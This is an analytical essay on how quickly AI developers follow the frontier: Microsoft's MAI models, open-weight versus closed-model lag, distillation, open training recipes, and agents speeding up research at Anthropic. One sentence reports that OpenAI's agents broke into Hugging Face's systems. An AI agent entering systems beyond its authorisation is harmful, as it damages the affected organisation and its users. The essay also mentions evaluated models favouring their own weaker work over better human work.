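Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology for years before it trained a competitive base model. For most of that time it wasn't free to try, so the delay doesn't show that access was of little help. Its old agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI and capped how much computation it could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Suleyman told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

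The October 2025 agreement removed the ban. According to The Executive Brief's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman says superintelligence is near, but Microsoft must stand alone*, Suleyman has since said that he began assembling a team and clusters large enough for frontier training only after the agreement. He has an interest in blaming the contract for the earlier results. But Bloomberg had also reported that Microsoft agreed not to pursue AGI, and OpenAI's summary of the new agreement lists independent AGI work as allowed.

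Microsoft also had little reason to compete. In 2024, Semafor's reporter thought that spending tens of billions of dollars on a rival model would make no sense while Microsoft could use OpenAI's.

It is also unclear how much Microsoft used what it could see. Microsoft says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, meaning that it didn't train the model on the outputs of other companies' models. Distillation is one of the main ways another developer's model can help, but Microsoft could still have borrowed designs or methods, and its models do use the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) as OpenAI's. The 2025 agreement sets compute thresholds that apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI. These were far above the largest training systems of the time, so they probably didn't restrict MAI-Base-2, but they give Microsoft a reason to keep OpenAI's technology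 out of its future models.

### Evidence on each side

MAI-1-preview is some evidence against the view that access to a frontier model is most of what a developer needs. Microsoft had a licence to some of the best models in the world, a large cluster and experienced researchers, but its model still came 24th. The cap might explain this if it kept the training run short, but neither the cap nor the length of the run is public.

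MAI-Base-1 is better evidence because Microsoft built its successor so soon afterwards. By Microsoft's measurements, MAI-Base-2 is between 6.3 and 12.7 times as compute-efficient as MAI-Base-1. If compute needs halve every eight months, as in the estimate for Meta, such gains would take 21 to 29 months, but Microsoft announced the two models less than five months apart. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from catching up with the best methods, which means that MAI-Base-1's recipe had been well behind them even though Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's methods. A limit on the size of a training run can't easily explain an inefficient recipe. Microsoft's refusal to use synthetic text and the newness of its team might each explain part of it.

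Microsoft recovered quickly, however. It finished pretraining MAI-Base-2 about 11 months after the October 2025 agreement. Suleyman had expected the company to need several years to get fully onto the path to the frontier. If he is right that the model took a quarter of the compute of GPT-5.6's base, Microsoft's training is now more efficient than OpenAI's older recipe, and whatever know-how Microsoft lacked delayed it by months rather than a decade.

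That speed may not have come from access to OpenAI's models. Meta, which had no such licence, took about nine months from its main wave of hiring to Muse Spark, although a finished assistant and a base model are different achievements. Microsoft had also hired researchers from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its access did give it an unusually clear target. It knew how well OpenAI's unreleased base models predicted text and roughly how much compute they had taken to train, which most companies trying to catch up have to guess.

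## How quickly open-weight releases let others reach the frontier

Microsoft could study OpenAI's models under a contract, but other developers have only what the leaders publish or sell, plus open-weight models. People often use the lag between closed and open-weight models to judge how far open weights spread the ability to build frontier models. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for models released in 2026 range from just over one month to eight months.

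### Measuring lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka names the closed models in the last two rows of the table, and the other three are inferred from release dates.

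| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release | Closed model that got there first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

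After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best one on 3 December, by which time its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. If a new leader appears every *P* days and is *L* days behind when it does, then:

average lag = L + P/2

A developer that is three months behind at each release, and releases every six months, is therefore six months behind on average.

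Closed models also improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the lag a lot. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored no higher than Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, its lag at release would have been at least 148 days instead of 64.

### Why the estimates differ

Other groups use different tests and rules. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR on the longest tasks, measured by how long a person would need, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) compared two indexes on the same model.

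Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), each tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The cybersecurity estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

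| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Best on each day, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4 |
| Mozilla | Leading open models, 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Maths, science, software and cybersecurity | 6 |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 | CAISI's overall measure | 8 |
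| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 was behind the frontier probably differ mainly because they use different benchmarks. The gap was about a month and a half on one index, three months on Raschka's and about five months on ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, according to scaling01, and Kimi K3 is good at those. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

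Open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests their developers can't see. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, about six points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. PortBench may simply be harder, which would spread the scores out, but Epoch AI also thinks open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks.

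The estimated lag between open-weight and closed models can change by months depending on the statistical rule used. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher would raise Epoch's estimate of the average lag from four months to six. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and the closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. On those scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, but both scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch's rule could count it as level.

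Mozilla's estimate depends on how fast closed models improve. They could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and their task length doubled every 5.5 months. Its figures fit together like this:

lag = log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

This figure measures how long ago closed models were at the level open models have reached now. But the length of tasks open models can complete doubled every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would take 3.1 months to reach the level of today's closed models.

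Projections can also give a longer lag. In July, scaling01 projected from ECI trends that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. That was probably too pessimistic, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index by November, and scaling01 estimated that Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview.

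In cybersecurity, the lag depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

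The estimates also differ on whether open models are catching up. AISI had measured a cybersecurity lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so that gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag has grown slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length, and others then work out how it did so. By the paper's measure, open-weight developers have matched the first model of each new kind in half the time they took for the previous kind.

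All these figures leave out models that developers have not released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, more than three months before the public could use Claude Fable 5. If Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, Amazon's Ergo was about 280 days behind what Anthropic had internally, rather than 175. The gap may be smaller, though, because the version staff had in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, and open-weight developers also finish models before they publish them.

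### What people did with the weights

Moonshot and Z.ai caught up with closed models without having their weights. A short lag behind closed models is therefore evidence that a capable developer can follow quickly without the leader's weights, but it doesn't show what anyone gained by downloading a model.

Many people who download a model only run it, which doesn't require knowing how to train one. In Mozilla's survey, 79 per cent of developers used open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

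Others adapted open-weight models with modest extra training. In 2023 academics fine-tuned Meta's first Llama model on conversations with ChatGPT to make a chatbot called Vicuna. Microsoft also adapted DeepSeek-R1, and RadixArk adapted GLM-5.2 with reinforcement learning. These projects produced useful chatbots and tools, but none produced a new frontier model.

Further training can add a major skill to an existing model. DeepSeek took Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models, which didn't reason at length, and trained them on answers from R1. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

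| Model | Active weights | AIME (competition maths) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

This kind of training can work with only about 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a pretraining run. It gave the largest Qwen model most of R1's ability on these tests, but no version beat R1. A developer that wants its model to surpass the teacher model needs another source of improvement, such as its own reinforcement learning.

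The developers that got furthest copied a published design and trained from random weights. The Chinese start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for Yi-34B in November 2023, but it prepared its own data and wrote its own training pipeline. Yi scored 117 on ECI, against 113 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, and took about a quarter less compute to train. It still scored well below GPT-4, which was released that March and scored 126.

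Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model's architecture is close to that of DeepSeek-V3, with more experts and fewer attention heads, and Moonshot added its own MuonClip method to keep training stable. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 took 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train and DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴. Copying the design may have saved Moonshot months of experiments, but the company still had to pay for a full-sized training run.

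Moonshot is the closest example of a developer that downloaded another's weights and went on to lead. Its models had overtaken DeepSeek's on ECI by the spring of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the best open-weight model on Raschka's index, although Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of it by 368 to 337. DeepSeek's technical report describes the design that Moonshot borrowed, so Moonshot could probably have done much the same without the weights. Smaller projects have also borrowed designs. Soofi S, for example, copied an NVIDIA architecture.

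There is no public example of a developer that started from someone else's released weights and went on to lead the frontier. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the companies with enough compute to lead already have good models of their own, and a company that used a rival's weights might not admit it.

### Why followers stay close

Published methods explain only part of the short lag. It also helps followers to know that something can be done, as it did with the atomic bomb. OpenAI didn't explain how it trained o1, but several companies had their own reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. Outside language models, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

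But the leaders can read the same papers and study the followers' open models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI points out that a method that helps both sides equally does not narrow a tenfold gap in compute. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that followers can't skip them.

The timing also limits how much Moonshot could have copied. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro only nine weeks after Claude Fable 5.1, not much longer than Beam's training runs took, so it must have chosen most of the design before it could examine Fable 5.1. It could have used the earlier Fable 5 as a guide, but by the autumn Moonshot was mostly developing models in parallel with the leaders rather than copying their latest model.

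Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, lets followers learn from leading models in a way that the leaders can't learn from theirs. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, cites an Anthropic report on the practice in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. It judged these to be attempts at distillation, which its terms of service forbid.

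Toner called the evidence of distillation strong but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow so fast. Her testimony treats models, algorithmic secrets, training data and hardware as separate assets, and distillation mostly supplies data. A developer who uses it can skip some steps but still needs the rest of the training pipeline. She said that Chinese researchers are innovative, and that rivals can also get secrets by hacking or hiring. In 2023, for example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company develops its technology.

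It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, enough to make a real difference to post-training. But the estimate of compute savings is based on a few cases with different measures, and distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers care about than on other work.

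One comparison suggests that followers have some source of efficiency beyond general algorithmic progress. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on ECI in January 2026, slightly below the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. At the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, six months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.7. Distillation, Moonshot's own skill and tuning for benchmarks could each account for part of the rest. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the real difference in compute may be smaller.

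In late 2026 the conditions behind fast following began to change. Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that American companies' defences against distillation were partly to blame. If so, even an experienced team relies on distillation enough that restricting it can delay a model. But only one source gave that explanation, and Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, that month.

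Compute may matter more than open-weight releases. On 19 November the US government began requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to The Business Times. It would still have its staff, its code and every open-weight model it has downloaded. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes earlier allegations that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips and the outputs of American models for Kimi K3, so Moonshot may depend on both.

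If Moonshot stayed three months behind at each release but released only once a year, its average lag would grow from six months to nine. The lag at release would probably grow too, because a developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Other open-weight developers could release models in the meantime, but the new rule also affects Z.ai, whose GLM-5.5 may now slip to 2027. Amazon isn't subject to the rule, but its best open-weight model is about three months further behind than Moonshot's.

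## Whether open recipes and AI coding agents are lowering the barrier

Once practitioners have written their know-how down or built it into a tool, newcomers can acquire it without meeting them. In AI training, some laboratories publish recipes complete enough for others to rerun, and AI agents can now do part of the engineering.

Open recipes and AI coding agents could both help a newcomer reach a fixed standard, such as Beam's performance, with less time, money and staff. That wouldn't necessarily bring the newcomer closer to the leading developers, who can read the same recipes and use the same agents or better ones.

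### Recipes that others can rerun

Anyone with enough GPUs can repeat the Olmo 3 run, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code as well as the weights. Marin's public log records the fixes its engineers tried before they found one that stopped their loss spikes, and finished code wouldn't show those failed attempts. Hugging Face's training playbook teaches working habits, such as reading samples of a model's output. Much of this is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could have written down earlier but hadn't.

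A recipe may work only near the size its developers tested. Olmo 3's larger model has 32 billion weights and trained on fewer than 6 trillion tokens. That took less than 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the number used in Beam's pretraining. A developer who wants to use the recipe at a larger scale has to change the settings. Marin's loss spikes appeared when its engineers scaled up a recipe that had worked for a model a quarter of the size.

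Published formulas for choosing settings solve only part of this problem. For Laguna XS.2, Poolside trained trial models of four sizes at six learning rates and five run lengths, then fitted a formula for the best peak learning rate at a fixed batch size:

η = 10^4.488 × N^(−0.464) × D^(−0.266)

N is the number of active weights and D is the number of training tokens. With ten times as many tokens, Poolside's formula lowers the learning rate by 46 per cent, and Reflection's formula for Beam lowers it by 52 per cent. Poolside used the Muon optimizer and Reflection used a variant of Adam, so another developer couldn't safely adopt either company's numbers. It could copy the procedure but would have to pay for its own trial runs. Poolside's formula gave a learning rate of about 0.00055, but its engineers used 0.0005 to leave a safety margin.

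Developers can't document decisions they didn't notice making. After training Laguna M.1, Poolside's engineers reviewed its design and data and found they had made some choices implicitly. For XS.2, they tested alternatives on a smaller model and changed four features of the architecture and training schedule. A competitor who had copied M.1 from a description would also have copied the untested choices, without being able to tell which ones they were.

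Software can sometimes supply know-how that its users don't realize they need. *Miles v0.1* describes two checks in its public reinforcement learning system. During a long task, each request should go to the machine that already holds the earlier part of the conversation. If a request arrives without the label needed to route it there, Miles stops with an error. Sending the request to any free machine instead would slow the run and leave no explanation in the logs. Miles also won't start an asynchronous run if training and generation share the same GPUs. SKT's engineers had no such warning when mismatched number formats ruined one of their runs. However, such checks can catch only mistakes that someone has already made or foreseen.

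### What Reflection borrowed and what it built

Reflection is an unusually well-documented newcomer. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both former Google DeepMind researchers, founded the company in 2024. It released Beam, its first open-weight model, about two and a half years later.

Most of Beam's design came from published work. The experts and router largely follow DeepSeek's, and the optimizer is a published variant of Adam called AdamC. Reflection's own changes to the architecture were mostly small adjustments for stability. Reflection based its training framework on NVIDIA's Megatron and used public software for attention (FlashAttention-4) and generating rollouts (SGLang).

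Reflection wrote more of its own software for running the cluster. The table, drawn from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, lists some of it.

| Job | Public software used | What Reflection built |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work to machines | Kubernetes | A scheduler that ranks all jobs and accounts for racks and the condition of each machine |
| Repairing machines | Kubernetes | A service that removes faulty machines, tries to repair them and tests them before they return |
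| Saving checkpoints | PyTorch | A separate program that can finish writing a checkpoint after the training job has crashed |
| Monitoring training | Weights & Biases, ClickHouse | A system that combines many measurements into one exchange between GPUs |
| Running sandboxes | Kubernetes, gVisor, Kata Containers | A gateway that spreads sandboxes over many clusters, and a filter for their network traffic |

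Public components did many of the individual jobs, and Reflection's code made them work together on thousands of machines. Reflection's engineers also had to test these components. They wrote a simple reference version of each important operation and compared its outputs and gradients with those of faster versions, using inputs that included extreme values. An update to a public library had to pass this kind of test before it could go into the code.

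This list doesn't show how long each part took to write or whether Reflection needed to write it. NVIDIA and Meta, for example, had already published tools for monitoring machine health, and a well-funded company may prefer its own. Beam also doesn't show what a team could do with documents alone, because Reflection's founders had worked at a leading laboratory.

The next table compares Beam with other open-weight models, using scores from Reflection's report. DeepSWE tests software engineering, Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many subjects.

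| | Beam | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 23.4 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion | 104 billion | 16 billion |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.6 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 90.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.0 | 40.5 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 39.1 |

On most of these tests Beam was close to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released about four months earlier, with little more than half as many active weights. This is a strong result for a first model, but newer open-weight models were already well ahead in software engineering. Size can't fully explain the gap, because GLM-5.3 is as large as GLM-5.2 and scored 17 points higher on DeepSWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has more total weights than Beam but uses fewer per token, and it scored 31 points higher. Other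 developers had been improving their methods while Reflection caught up to an earlier standard.

### Newcomers with smaller budgets

The South Korean companies Upstage and SKT trained large models with much less compute than Reflection. Poolside used somewhat more. The table gives approximate operation counts for pretraining.

| Model | Operations | Main borrowings | Main in-house work |
|---|---|---|---|
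| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Moonshot's linear attention | Data selection, reuse of its own earlier weights |
| A.X K2 (SKT) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek's attention, NVIDIA's web and code data | Korean data, a cheaper way to introduce sparse attention |
| Beam (Reflection) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek's routing, NVIDIA's Megatron | Cluster software, data pipeline |
| Laguna M.1 (Poolside) | At least 4.2 × 10²⁴ | TorchTitan, a published version of Muon | Scheduler, experiment tracking, expert kernels |

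SKT's team had a fixed budget of 512 B200 GPUs for about 70 days, or 860,000 GPU-hours. It had 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text but only enough compute to train on about half, so it kept the text that seemed most useful and saved the hardest for later stages. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* says that the model beat its predecessor, A.X K1, by more than 30 points on some benchmarks, despite training on fewer tokens. The data and architecture had also changed, but the gain suggests that a team can learn a lot from a first attempt.

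Published ideas can reduce the number of tokens needed to train a model. Upstage took a form of attention with a fixed-size memory, which Moonshot had published, and tried it in a model with 10 billion weights. It also removed the signals that tell ordinary attention where each token is. Together, the two changes cut the tokens needed to reach a given loss by about 17 per cent. With a few smaller changes, the new design needed 210 billion tokens to score 55 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions, compared with 671 billion for the old design.

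Upstage also found a partial exception to the rule that a model with a new architecture has to start from random numbers. Solar Open 2 has 250 billion weights, and Upstage copied 5.7 billion of them, or 2.3 per cent, from the smaller Solar Open 1. These included the tables that represent tokens and most of the weights in the ordinary attention layers. Nearly all the weights it didn't copy were in the experts, which started from random numbers. Upstage could reuse the old weights because it had kept the same tokenizer, number of layers and width.

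In a test on a model with 200 billion weights, the copied weights cut the tokens needed to reach a loss of 1.8 from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*. The saving over the whole run is unclear. If it was fixed at 8.9 billion tokens, it was less than a thousandth of the roughly 12 trillion tokens that Solar Open 2 trained on. But the advantage was still growing when the test ended, and if the saving had stayed at 42 per cent throughout the run, it would have reached trillions of tokens. Someone with another developer's weights could try the same method, but would also have to copy the tokenizer and the main dimensions.

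### Agents that do the engineering

Poolside's AI agents design and run experiments on model design, monitor training runs, debug problems and analyse results. The agents use the same records of past runs as the company's researchers. They can trace a finished model to the run that produced it, or a piece of training text to its original document. Poolside expects agents to eventually pursue whole lines of research on their own, but gives no figures for how much work they save now.

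This arrangement makes a company's own records more useful, so two companies could get different amounts of help from the same agent. An agent at Poolside can look up experiments that failed years ago or yesterday, whereas an agent at a new company can consult only published results.

*No Second Run* describes the closest example of a newcomer relying on AI coding agents. The team used agents to search its code and settings, and they helped it fix five faults in about a month. One fault returned during the main run, so a person still had to judge whether a repair had worked.

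Epoch AI has tested AI models on this kind of judgement, using tasks from its own work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65 per cent for the two leading models.

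A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. But two Claude models reached the contractor standard in analysing a data centre.

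Designing graphics and writing articles have little to do with running a cluster, so the low marks don't show that agents are bad at training engineering. The reasons for the marks are more relevant. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. An agent with these habits might stop at the first explanation for a loss spike. But the best average rose by 17 points in less than a month, if the two rounds are comparable.

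Agents also have different strengths. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including using AI to improve AI. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering. A newcomer that relied on the overall ranking might choose the wrong agent for writing training code.

An AI agent's ability to debug a large cluster is harder to test than its ability to code or do research. Some of the faults that stopped Beam, such as a failed network card that left the job hanging, depended on many machines exchanging data. A test on one machine can check whether an agent understands the code but can't fully reproduce such faults. To let its agents practice on them, a newcomer would have to take thousands of GPUs away from other work. Conventional software such as ByteDance's ByteRobust already handles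 much of the routine debugging, which leaves the unusual cases for agents and people.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Agents seem to have had a large effect at Anthropic, a leading developer. From August to October 2026, a small team from the evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

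Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This main estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but it thought causes other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025.

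Anthropic's unreleased models show that AI progress didn't just jump once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continue at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that it did. Outsiders therefore have trouble seeing how fast a leading developer is progressing, and they can't use the models that are helping it.

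METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

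Anthropic's stated reason is some evidence that part of its lead depends on secret know-how, since the company evidently believes that facts in a report could speed up rivals who have neither its weights nor its staff. But a company has other reasons to keep its methods private, and it may overestimate how useful they would be to others.

According to Mowshowitz, the redactions also cover METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. But without the analysis, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's progress depends mainly on its agents, its people or its chips, only some of which a newcomer could buy.

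Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. In August, it said publicly that AI had made the research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and that it considered more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

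Faster coding doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. Suppose agents can help with a share *f* of the work and do that share *s* times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If *f* is a half, the project can go at most twice as fast, even if the agents work instantly. If *f* is 0.8 and *s* is 5, it goes about 2.8 times as fast. METR researcher Thomas Kwa applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic in a post on the forum LessWrong, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. A commenter on the post described meeting this limit on a team that used agents to test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

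The formula also applies to a newcomer. Agents can shorten the months spent writing software, but a training run still takes weeks unless the new software is more efficient or the developer adds GPUs. Beam's pretraining and main reinforcement learning run took about seven weeks of Reflection's two and a half years. If most of the remaining time went into engineering, agents could have saved the company a lot of time.

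### A lower barrier and a wider gap

There is a strong case that the barrier is falling for models somewhat behind the frontier. SKT and Upstage trained competitive open-weight models with a third to a half of Beam's compute, using designs and data that other developers had published. Coding agents also help by providing some of the knowledge that a company could once get only by hiring an experienced engineer. A newcomer can ask an agent to explain a public training library, adapt it to a new cluster or write the tests for a new kernel.

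All of these companies started with experience, however. Upstage and SKT had each trained a large model before, and Reflection's founders came from DeepMind. If a team with no such experience matched Beam using public recipes and agents, that would be much stronger evidence that the know-how had become easy to acquire.

Leading labs also gain from agents, and they get the best ones first, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview. They also have more records for their agents to search and more GPUs to run the experiments the agents propose. Pretraining MAI-Base-2 took Microsoft 17 times as many GPU-hours as SKT used, on closely related chips. If agents make experiments easy to design and code, chip supply will limit more of the work.

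A newcomer can therefore shorten its lag in months while falling further behind in ability. Suppose the leader gains one point a month on some index and a follower matches each score six months later, so the follower is six points behind. Agents then double the leader's pace to two points a month. If they also cut the follower's delay to three months, it is still six points behind. If they cut the delay only to four months, it is eight points behind, even though its lag has shrunk by a third. People usually measure the lag between open-weight and closed models in months, and that lag could shrink in the same way without the open-weight models getting any closer in ability.

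A newcomer that relies on someone else's agents may also end up like the laboratory that bought its laser, with a working product but little idea how to design the next one. It can use open-weight agents to avoid depending on a closed model's owner, though the best of them are some months behind closed ones.

Open-weight agents also weaken the claim that weights don't confer the ability to train a successor. Beam's weights contain no logbook or training code, but Beam can write and debug code, so anyone who downloads it gets some help with the engineering. A thief who took the weights of a leading company's best internal model would get more help, but would still need the chips, and the agent would have to work without the company's data and experiment records. As models get better at training engineering, their weights will provide more of the ability to build the next model.
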